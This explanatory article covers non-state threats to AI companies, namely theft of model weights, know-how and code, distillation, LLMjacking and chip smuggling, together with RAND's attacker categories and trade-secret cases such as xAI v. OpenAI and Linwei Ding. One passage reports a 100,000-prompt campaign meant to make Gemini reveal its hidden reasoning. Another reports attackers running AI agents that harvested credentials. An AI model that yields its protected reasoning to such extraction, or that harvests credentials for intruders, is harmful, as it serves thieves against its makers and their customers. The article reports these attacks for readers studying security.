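# Non-state threats to AI technology: companies and criminal groups, and how they differ from state threats

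## Who attacks AI companies without working for a state, and what they want

Non-state threats to AI technology are companies, criminal groups and individuals who take or use an AI company's property without permission and without a government's orders. Foreign intelligence services want much of the same property. The two kinds of attacker are sometimes hard to tell apart, because a private company may copy a competitor's model with its government's knowledge.

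The usual victims are companies that build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Training such a model takes a great deal of data, specialised chips and research experience. Customers then use the finished model over the internet, often through an API, which lets their programs send requests to the model and receive answers. Smaller firms that run models or store data for other businesses hold some of the same valuable assets.

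### What there is to take

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever holds them can run it. The American research organisation RAND (2024) focused its study of AI security on weights because they embody nearly everything expensive about training. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and pays only for the computing needed to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. The thief also needs the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The thief can then run the model without its maker's monitoring or restrictions, and the maker cannot get it back. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing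 press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

Algorithmic know-how is the methods, code and experience needed to train a model. It gives a thief no working product, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make the model more useful. Someone who stole this technique before it was published would have had an advantage for several generations of models. The owner cannot change a stolen method like a password. The loss shrinks only when others discover the same method or a better one replaces it, which may take weeks or years.

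Source code contains many of those methods, and often passwords and keys as well. The owner can replace stolen passwords and keys but can't recover code that others have copied. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a seller was offering Mistral code that looked much like code leaked in May, and that Mistral denied any new breach. If Mistral is right, code from the earlier theft was still for sale four months after it leaked.

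Training data varies in its value to a thief. AI companies scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, as RAND points out, so they never had exclusive control over that part. The rest is valuable because the company has cleaned, selected or commissioned it, and stealing it saves a thief that work. Here too, the company cannot recover a copy once someone steals it.

A competitor can also collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own, usually weaker, model on them, a technique called distillation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini. The attackers tried to make Gemini print its full reasoning instead of the summary it normally shows users, apparently to reproduce its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised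 the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning. A company can close the accounts behind such a campaign, but it cannot retrieve answers it has already sent.

Stolen access, also called LLMjacking, is the use of a model through someone else's account or key without permission. The thief gets computing at the owner's expense, or access to a model that its maker would not sell to him. This is the easiest loss to stop, since the owner can cancel the key, but cancelling it does not undo the charges or whatever the thief did with the model. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access.

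Unlike everything above, AI chips are usually bought rather than stolen. A smuggler buys them and passes them to a customer who is legally barred from having them. The manufacturer has been paid, and the injured party is the government whose restriction has failed. Once the chips are running in a data centre abroad, that government has few practical ways to recover them.

### Who takes it, and how

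Rival firms want to catch up for less than their own research would cost. They can hire people who know the leader's methods, or they can query the leader's model. Stealing high technology used to require a break-in, but when a company sells its model as a service, customers can learn from the model by using it. Google Threat Intelligence Group found frequent copying attempts in 2025 by private companies around the world and by researchers. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) calls the practice "a type of corporate espionage". Google is describing conduct that targets it and breaks its terms of service, and a court might describe that conduct differently.

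Employees who leave to join or start a competitor don't need to break in, because they already have access. An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses access given for work. Some copy files before they leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 US indictment of a Chinese national who, according to prosecutors, uploaded technical information from a large US technology firm and left to start a company. Others take what they remember and may not realise that this knowledge belongs to their old employer. Insiders usually act for money or to advance their careers, but a grievance or political conviction can also motivate them.

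Extortion groups care about AI only because its owners can pay. They steal material that would hurt the victim if published, demand money to keep it private, and sell it if the victim refuses. They commonly get in with stolen passwords or through supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker breaks into many organisations at once by tampering with software that they all use. They can also get in through suppliers. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that a well-known profit-seeking criminal group had taken billing information and digital keys. Later that month, intruders entered through an outside cloud provider, reached the company's development machines and ran their own program there, according to Greig. They obtained datasets and other AI-related data. The damage spread to Fireworks' customers. One of them, the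 software company Notion, disconnected its systems and shut down a feature.

Account resellers sell access to AI models. Proxy resellers do this through accounts that hide the real user, which suits customers who want a discount and those the AI company refuses to serve. Some of the accounts are stolen. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for account credentials, and TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that thieves use stolen keys to set up proxy services. The trade has begun to specialise, with some groups breaking in and then passing the access to others who resell it.

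Smugglers profit by selling chips above the ordinary price to customers who are barred from buying them. They use front companies, false paperwork and shipments through third countries.

Hobbyists want to try something they don't have access to, or to be recognized for getting in. They rely mostly on other people's carelessness. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and talkative former employees.

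Each of these attackers can use only some of what they could steal. Model weights are useful to anyone who can rent enough computing power to run them. A thief who lacks chips, data and engineers can do little with a stolen training recipe except sell it to someone who has them. This is probably part of the reason criminals go after keys and customer data, which they can quickly turn into money, while rival firms go after methods and models' answers.

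### RAND's five categories of attacker

RAND proposed five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, for comparing attackers as different as a bored student, a gang and a spy service. It did so after consulting experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which define each category by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

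| Category | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
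| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access to sensitive resources | Leading criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
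| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The serious non-state attackers therefore all fall into OC3, though they differ widely. An insider may have no hacking skill or budget but may be a senior member of the research team. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates because robust defence against either costs about the same, but it concedes that the necessary measures only partly overlap. A company that has spent heavily on keeping gangs out may therefore have done little to guard against a departing engineer. RAND's security standard for stopping OC2 attackers does not account for insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

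Corporate spies don't fit the OC3 budget well. A large AI company could easily spend more than $1 million on stealing from a rival, and could put a hundred people on the job. It would still lack the rest of the OC4 definition, which includes legal cover and the ability to intercept communications infrastructure. A company's employees can go to prison for burglary, but an intelligence officer working at home for his own government usually can't. This legal risk seems the best reason for leaving industrial espionage in OC3, though it is a weaker reason where a government protects the company.

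Attackers with more resources have more ways to get at model weights. RAND listed 38 methods and asked experts how feasible each was for each category of attacker. Eight were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The experts agreed more closely about the weaker attackers than about the state-level ones, whose operations mostly stay secret, so the ratings for weaker attackers are more reliable.

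The scale classifies operations, not organisations, so an intelligence agency can run a low-budget OC2 attack, and a crude break-in doesn't rule out a state. Its figures for staff and time also date from 2024, before AI agents could do much of an attacker's work. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected profit-seeking attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. The agents followed prepared instructions and collected thousands of credentials in under six hours, with no operator handling the troubleshooting. The estimate of ten professionals and several months may now be too high for some OC3 work.

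### Why know-how is harder to lock up than weights

The large size of a model's weights greatly helps the defender. RAND assumes that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or block. The owner can keep the file on a few guarded servers, ban it from laptops, and let staff use the model through software that never gives them the weights.

Little of this works for know-how, which sits in code, design documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of everyone who has worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that determine how exposed a piece of know-how is: its size and complexity, how many people need it for their work, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can work it out by watching the product. A trick that takes three sentences to explain is easier to steal than a training system with tens of thousands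 of lines of code, and some of the most important advances are short. Participants in the study's workshop said that something like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The study therefore covers much more than hacking. It lists 44 methods of attack, six of which are new to RAND's framework and specific to know-how. They include learning from former employees, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and elicitation, in which a spy draws out secrets through what feels like a friendly technical conversation. AI research is unusually open to elicitation because its conferences exist for such conversations. An AI coding assistant that has read the company's entire codebase can also leak secrets by suggesting secret code to an employee who has no right to see it.

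These ratings are the informed opinions of twenty experts about what is feasible, not a count of real thefts. RAND consulted the experts in 2025 through a workshop and written exercises. They strongly agreed that the main defence is compartmentalisation, which means splitting knowledge so that few people hold all of it. They disagreed about how far to go, because researchers make progress partly by combining ideas from different projects, and strict separation makes this harder. Neither side denied the threat or the drawback for research.

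### Trade secrets and export controls

These cases rely mainly on two bodies of law, which protect different people. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The American federal definition, in U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers all forms of scientific, technical and business information, including methods, processes and program code, whether written in a notebook or stored on a server. Since 2016, the value has had to come from the information being unknown to other people who could profit from it, rather than to the public at large. An AI method may therefore be a trade secret because competitors do not know it.

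In a criminal case, the prosecution must also prove that the owner took reasonable measures to guard the secret, though it need not prove that nobody ever disclosed it, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, guidance for juries in federal courts in the western United States. Weak security can therefore let a thief in and also weaken the case against the thief. The requirement is awkward for know-how, which a company has to share widely among its staff to use it.

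The U.S. Code defines "improper means" to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty to keep a secret. It expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation, so a rival who buys a product, studies it and works out how it was made has not misappropriated anything. Distillation is harder to classify, because learning from a model's answers resembles reverse engineering, while opening thousands of accounts under false names looks more like misrepresentation.

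Export controls forbid selling listed goods or technology to certain countries, companies or uses without a licence. A sale can break them even when the goods or technology are not secret and the owner sells willingly, so most chip smuggling falls under export controls rather than the law of theft.

### Whether it matters who sent the thief

Some defenses work no matter who employs the attacker. A cancelled key is useless to a gang and a spy service alike, and RAND's scale sorts attacks by capability, not by who is behind them. The evidence about who is attacking is uneven. During 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-linked hacking groups it tracks, but it often saw private companies trying to copy Gemini. This is good evidence that commercial copying is common, but much weaker evidence about states, because victims are least likely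 to detect the best state operations.

American law has a separate and heavier offence, economic espionage, for trade secret theft meant to benefit a foreign government, its agents or a "foreign instrumentality". Under the U.S. Code, a private company is a foreign instrumentality if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it. In September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026), American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, potentially with their government's knowledge. Even if entirely true, the accusation would not by itself make the companies foreign instrumentalities, because the definition does not cover a government merely knowing what a company is doing.

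Each theft or unauthorised use therefore raises the questions of whether the victim would have needed different defences if a government had sent the attacker, and whether prosecutors, courts or export officials would then have had different powers to respond.

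## Hiring a rival's staff: xAI against OpenAI

A company may hire a competitor's engineers but may not use them to obtain the competitor's trade secrets. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets this way. It first sued Xuechen Li, an engineer leaving for OpenAI, and a month later sued OpenAI over the departures of eight employees. In June 2026 a federal judge permanently dismissed the case against OpenAI before trial, without deciding whether the employees had stolen anything.

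### The suit against Xuechen Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first twenty or so engineers and helped to train Grok. The rest of this account comes mainly from xAI's *Complaint* (2025) of 28 August 2025, so it gives one side's version. In June and July 2025 xAI arranged for him to sell about $7 million of his shares. On 25 July, the day the last of the money arrived, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage that he controlled. He renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start on 19 August. According to xAI, Li later admitted the copying in a handwritten document and in meetings, with his lawyer present each time.

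xAI also described at length the precautions that trade secret law requires. It ran background checks and security training, encrypted its employees' devices, and had staff sign a contract that obliged them to return confidential material when they left. Li signed a certificate on his last day, a standard form in which departing employees confirm that they have searched for and returned all company documents. None of this stops someone with legitimate access from copying files, though the contract did make it easier to sue him.

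xAI got quick results against Li. At a hearing on 2 September his lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order. The trade secret litigator Sarah Tishler explains its effect: the order barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its information, and OpenAI then withdrew his job offer, according to Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*.

Li also faced a criminal investigation. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe (1)* (2025) reports that his lawyer worried at the same hearing that parts of the order could force Li to incriminate himself. Beck Reed Riden, Tishler's law firm, identifies the FBI as the investigating agency. Theft of trade secrets is a federal crime under the Economic Espionage Act, and in Tishler's account the FBI has to show that Li took a genuine trade secret and meant to use it for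 OpenAI's benefit, knowing that this would harm xAI. Anything Li told xAI's lawyers in the civil case could help prosecutors, but refusing to answer could count against him in that case. He invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself when asked whether he had shared xAI's secrets with OpenAI. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged him by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the investigation is still open.

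### Eight departures

xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September 2025. It accused its rival of a "deeply troubling pattern" of hiring xAI staff to get at the technology behind Grok, and said it had discovered the campaign while investigating Li, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. The case went to Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco. She set out her provisional view of each employee in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), and Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) adds detail on what xAI said each had done.

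| Former xAI employee | xAI's allegation | Lin's response |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li, engineer | Uploaded the entire source code to a personal cloud account; disclosed secrets in an OpenAI job interview | Nothing showed that OpenAI encouraged the copying or recognised any secrets, and Li never worked there |
| Jimmy Fraiture, engineer | Copied source code to his own device and took a recording of Musk discussing company plans | Nothing showed that he used either at OpenAI |
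| A finance executive | Responded with hostility when xAI asked for a signed leaving certificate, then took a data-centre job at OpenAI | People have many reasons to be hostile to an employer they are leaving |
| Two employees | Kept work chats on personal devices and shared information from them with an unidentified third party | Nothing showed that the chats held trade secrets, or that sharing them was part of a job at OpenAI |
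| One employee | Tried to open an internal xAI document on data-centre optimisation after joining OpenAI | The attempt failed |
| Two employees | Left for OpenAI | xAI alleged no specific act |

Only Li and Fraiture were accused of taking source code. Both had communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, around the time they copied it. The recruiter had sent Li a link to what xAI believed was cloud storage and, around the time of one download, had replied "nw!" to a message from Li whose contents are unknown.

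OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) gave an innocent explanation for most of this. OpenAI argued that the link led to ordinary recruitment paperwork, and pointed out that xAI had said the code went to Li's personal account. It also pointed out that, by xAI's own account, Fraiture had deleted the code while on garden leave, a paid notice period away from work, before he started at OpenAI on 2 September. OpenAI called the suit an attempt to frighten xAI's staff out of leaving.

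### What xAI had to show

xAI sued under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets the owner of a trade secret bring a civil case in federal court. The owner must show that it has a valid trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. A defendant can misappropriate a secret by:

- acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means
- disclosing it without the owner's consent
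- using it without the owner's consent

A company is also responsible if it induces someone else to do these things. It may be responsible when its employees use stolen secrets as part of their job and at least partly for its benefit, even if it told them not to. But it is not responsible for a theft that a recruit committed before starting work, unless the recruit or the company later uses what was stolen.

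OpenAI asked Lin to dismiss the case at the outset. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they make the claim plausible. Facts that fit misconduct and ordinary business equally well are not enough. If the case survives, the plaintiff can usually demand the defendant's documents and question its staff under oath, a process called discovery. Without discovery, the plaintiff may never find out what happened inside the other company.

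Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News Service. She found that a recruiter's contact with two people who were copying files did not make it plausible that the recruiter had encouraged the copying. She also could not infer that Fraiture had used the code just because he had taken it a month before starting a similar job. If she did, she said, an employer would risk liability whenever it hired someone who had secretly kept files from a previous job.

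She wrote that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple" of the employees, but that OpenAI was the only defendant in the case. The restraining order against Li also weakened xAI's case. As Tishler points out, xAI had kept Li out of OpenAI, so it could not argue that he had used xAI's secrets there.

Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. The company asked for a six-month pause to gather more evidence, partly from its other litigation, and she refused. She thought xAI should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

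### The job interview

xAI's amended complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li had allegedly given to OpenAI while it was recruiting him. OpenAI denied that the presentation had ever happened, but Lin considered whether it would make OpenAI liable if it had. She concluded that it would not, and on 15 June 2026 she dismissed the case without allowing xAI to try again. Her reasons are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*.

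xAI argued that OpenAI had picked out Li because he was a senior engineer working on Grok 4's post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a useful product. OpenAI was behind in this area, xAI said, and it routinely asks engineers to present a past project. It must therefore have known that it was inviting Li to reveal secrets. Lin rejected the last step. Asking candidates about previous work is a routine part of hiring, and candidates can answer without giving anything secret away. If the question alone counted as encouragement to steal, every employer that asked it would risk a lawsuit.

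xAI's other argument was that OpenAI should have realised what it was hearing. Li's slides covered xAI's training recipes and which of them had worked best, and the first page carried the words "confidential material". Lin found too many gaps between that label and OpenAI's knowledge. Li might have used the slides as notes without showing them. The interviewers might have taken "confidential" to refer to the recruitment itself, which Li had promised OpenAI to keep private. Even if they understood it to mean xAI's information, they might have thought the material sensitive without recognising a trade secret. xAI had not filed the slides with its complaint, so the judge could not see how much detail they gave.

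She contrasted this with a 2019 case brought by the biotechnology company Genentech, in which the defendant had allegedly received a report with Genentech's name and "Internal Only" on the cover, along with an instruction not to show it to others. xAI had nothing as clear. Li's silence did not help xAI either, because even if it suggested that he had shared secrets, it did not show what OpenAI knew.

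Lin added that xAI would have lost even if it had shown that OpenAI knew. She read the Act to mean that "acquiring" a secret requires doing something to get it, not merely hearing it from a candidate.

Lin's point about interviews is hard to dispute, since firms need to ask candidates what they have done. Her point about passive receipt is more worrying for AI companies, because some of their most valuable know-how can be passed on in a conversation. On her interpretation, a company that hears a rival's training recipe from a candidate breaks the Act only if it did something to obtain the recipe or later uses or discloses it. If the company did use the recipe, the rival would still have to find out about it.

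### Seeing use from outside

That is especially difficult with AI. Tishler compares it with older disputes, in which a competitor might suddenly approach the victim's customers or start using the victim's manufacturing process. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell whether it used a particular xAI method to train a model. She suggests looking for indirect signs, such as an unexpected jump in capability or a patent application that could only reflect the plaintiff's work. But a jump in capability has many possible causes, and companies that keep their methods secret don't patent them.

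Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, had better evidence than xAI when it sued Uber in February 2017. It said a supplier had accidentally copied it on an email with drawings of an Uber circuit board that closely resembled its own. Waymo also accused a former engineer, Anthony Levandowski, of downloading about 14,000 files before he left to found a start-up that Uber later bought. The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its technology. Similar performance by two language models is weaker evidence of copying than similar circuit boards, which an engineer can compare directly, because models may perform alike for other reasons.

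### Apple against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI in the same federal district on 10 July 2026, in a case about consumer hardware rather than AI models. Apple alleges a coordinated scheme to speed up OpenAI's move into devices, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. The other defendants are io Products, a hardware start-up that OpenAI acquired, and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan. Tan had spent 24 years at Apple, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026).

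Apple's allegations go further than xAI's. It accuses the two men of using its information to help develop OpenAI's hardware, and of drawing out more inside knowledge when they interviewed Apple employees for jobs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that Apple also says they taught new recruits how to avoid scrutiny when leaving. If these allegations are true, people gathered and used Apple's secrets as part of their work for OpenAI, which is the link to the company that Lin found missing in xAI's case. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that in August Apple said at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level".

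OpenAI says it knows of no evidence that the complaint has merit, and the defendants have agreed to a forensic inspection. OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Apple. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that OpenAI accused a former employee of giving Apple files about an unreleased AI product and asked for time to investigate a possible counterclaim.

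Unlike xAI, Apple has already gained access to OpenAI's records. On 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered the defendants to produce some documents quickly and allowed Apple to question three individuals and two companies, OpenAI and io Products, under oath. He called Apple's concerns about the preservation of evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues, according to Mendes (2026) in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*. It will also collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*.

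Davila said in mid-October that he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction against use of the secrets, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). It is unclear whether he has formally granted it. In his latest reported ruling, from late October, he ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

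None of these steps decides whether OpenAI did anything wrong. Davila applied the same rule as Lin in 2023, in Apple's suit against the chip start-up Rivos. He held that an employee's merely possessing Apple's information was not enough to infer that the employee had used it in his new job. OpenAI's lawyers cited that decision against xAI.

### Job mobility and non-compete agreements

Many employers elsewhere in the United States try to avoid such disputes with non-compete agreements, which forbid employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. California law voids these agreements. The state's courts also reject "inevitable disclosure", the theory that a person who moves to a very similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. Tishler traces the reasoning to a 2002 California decision, *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*, in which the court said that accepting the theory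 would in effect impose non-competes that employees had never signed.

In an influential 1999 paper, *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that Silicon Valley outgrew the technology cluster around Boston partly because California let engineers carry knowledge from firm to firm, while Massachusetts enforced non-competes. The two regions differed in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), found that computer workers changed employers more often in California than in computer clusters elsewhere. They found no such difference outside the computer industry, although California's ban on non-competes covers every industry.

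Michigan provides a better test, because it started enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when its legislature repealed an older law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors' moves between employers then fell by about 8% relative to states that still did not enforce non-competes. This is good evidence that non-competes keep people in their jobs, but it does not measure whether they reduce innovation.

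Other research supports the employers' argument that they invest more when staff cannot easily leave. Evan Starr's *Consider This* (2019) found that workers received more training in states that enforced non-competes more strictly, though they also earned less. Jessica Jeffers's *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (2024) found that stricter enforcement led existing knowledge-intensive firms to invest more in equipment and other physical capital, while fewer new firms entered those industries. A state therefore has to choose between helping established companies and helping those their employees might start. These studies cover the wider economy, and an AI company may have more to lose than most when a researcher leaves with methods that were expensive to discover.

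AI companies say they depend on trade secret law. xAI told the court that trade secrets protect nearly everything it develops, from model weights to know-how. Lawyers attribute the recent growth in trade secret suits to fierce competition for engineers and the lack of other legal protection for AI technology, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. Firms in California can also protect themselves by restricting who sees which methods, paying people to stay, or putting them on garden leave, as xAI did with Fraiture.

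Lawsuits also work better when a departing employee has copied files. xAI obtained a restraining order against Li within five days of suing him because it could point to files he had copied. Its case would have been much weaker if he had copied nothing and only remembered how xAI trained Grok. California deliberately leaves people free to take that kind of experience to a competitor, and a former employer can act only if it can show that someone is disclosing or using a trade secret.

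## An employee who took Google's designs for his own start-up: Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages about the company's AI supercomputers and then founded a start-up in China that promised investors something similar. Unlike xAI, which could not show that OpenAI had used its files, American prosecutors could show what Ding planned to do with Google's. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of trade secret theft and economic espionage. Seven months later the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and an investor under a law that does not require a link to a government.

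### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to help develop software for its supercomputing data centres, where thousands of chips work together to train a single AI model. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the stolen documents described Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units) and its systems based on graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells. They also covered the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a custom network card. Google intended some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

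Ding took information on how to build the machines that companies use to train models. The charges did not involve model weights. A start-up could hardly manufacture Google's chips from documents alone, but a proven design for coordinating thousands of chips might have saved it a lot of trial and error.

He began copying in May 2022. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports that he pasted information from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Software that looks for company files leaving the network may not recognise their contents in a new PDF. Google did not discover these uploads until December 2023.

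By April 2023 Ding had transferred 1,255 documents, which the government estimated at 14,000 pages. The Justice Department usually cites a lower figure of more than 2,000 pages, which apparently covers only the material containing trade secrets.

### Two start-ups and a borrowed badge

According to the March 2024 indictment, Ding was involved with two Chinese technology companies while he worked at Google and told Google about neither. In June 2022, less than a month after his first upload, the head of the first, a young company, offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he met investors on that company's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded the second company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was acting as its chief executive.

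Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to VOA Chinese (2026). He also joined a programme run by MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator founded by Qi Lu, a former Microsoft and Baidu executive. MiraclePlus gives new companies money in return for shares and introduces them to other investors. Ding presented Zhisuan at the MiraclePlus conference in November 2023, while Google was still paying him.

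In early December Google noticed Ding uploading more files from China. He told its investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything, much like the certificate Li signed on leaving xAI. Days later he downloaded the stolen documents from his cloud account to his laptop. He resigned on 26 December and had already booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

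Google then learned about the conference. It cut off Ding's access, searched its records of his network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security video showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the door of a Google building so that Ding would appear to be at work while he was in China. FBI agents searched his home the day before his flight and arrested him in March.

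Google's monitoring caught a late upload but missed nearly a year of copying before it. A presentation that Ding had given to investors prompted the full search.

### Theft and economic espionage

Prosecutors first charged Ding only with theft of trade secrets, and added economic espionage in February 2025. Both are offences under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. They cover the same acts, such as knowingly copying, uploading, downloading or possessing a secret without permission, but require different states of mind.

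| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | A foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent; the thief must intend or know that the offence will benefit it | Anyone other than the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any | Economic |
| Harm to the owner | No requirement | The thief must intend or know that the offence will injure the owner |
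| Link to commerce | No requirement | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it |
| Maximum for a person, per count | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
| Maximum fine for an organisation, per count | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

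An engineer who steals trade secrets on his own initiative commits economic espionage if he intends the theft to benefit a foreign government or knows that it will. Prosecutors therefore had to prove what Ding intended or knew when he stole Google's documents, but not that Chinese officials had asked for them or ever received them.

Zhisuan was Ding's own business, and helping a private Chinese company would amount only to theft. To prove espionage, the Justice Department argued that Ding also meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government, by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and working on custom chips.

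### The verdict and the missing link to the state

The trial in San Francisco lasted 11 days. Ding's lawyers argued that documents open to thousands of Google employees could not be trade secrets. On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted him on seven counts of each offence, one for each category of trade secret. It took three hours to decide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

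Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to overturn the verdict. In June Chhabria rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, as Law360's *USA v. Ding* records. Later that month he denied Ding a new trial but postponed deciding whether the government had proved an intent to benefit China, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

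The evidence of that intent came largely from Ding's efforts to raise money. In presentations to investors, he stressed that Chinese national policy prioritised AI and innovation. VOA Chinese reports that in late 2023 he applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government and wrote that he planned to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power. Prosecutors also relied on signs from September and October 2023 that he wanted to work with state-controlled bodies.

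This evidence has an obvious commercial explanation. A founder who wants to attract public money, or investors who follow it, has good reason to say his company serves national goals. He may also believe this and want to help his government as well as himself. But the application is weak evidence of which motives Ding had, and prosecutors had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt.

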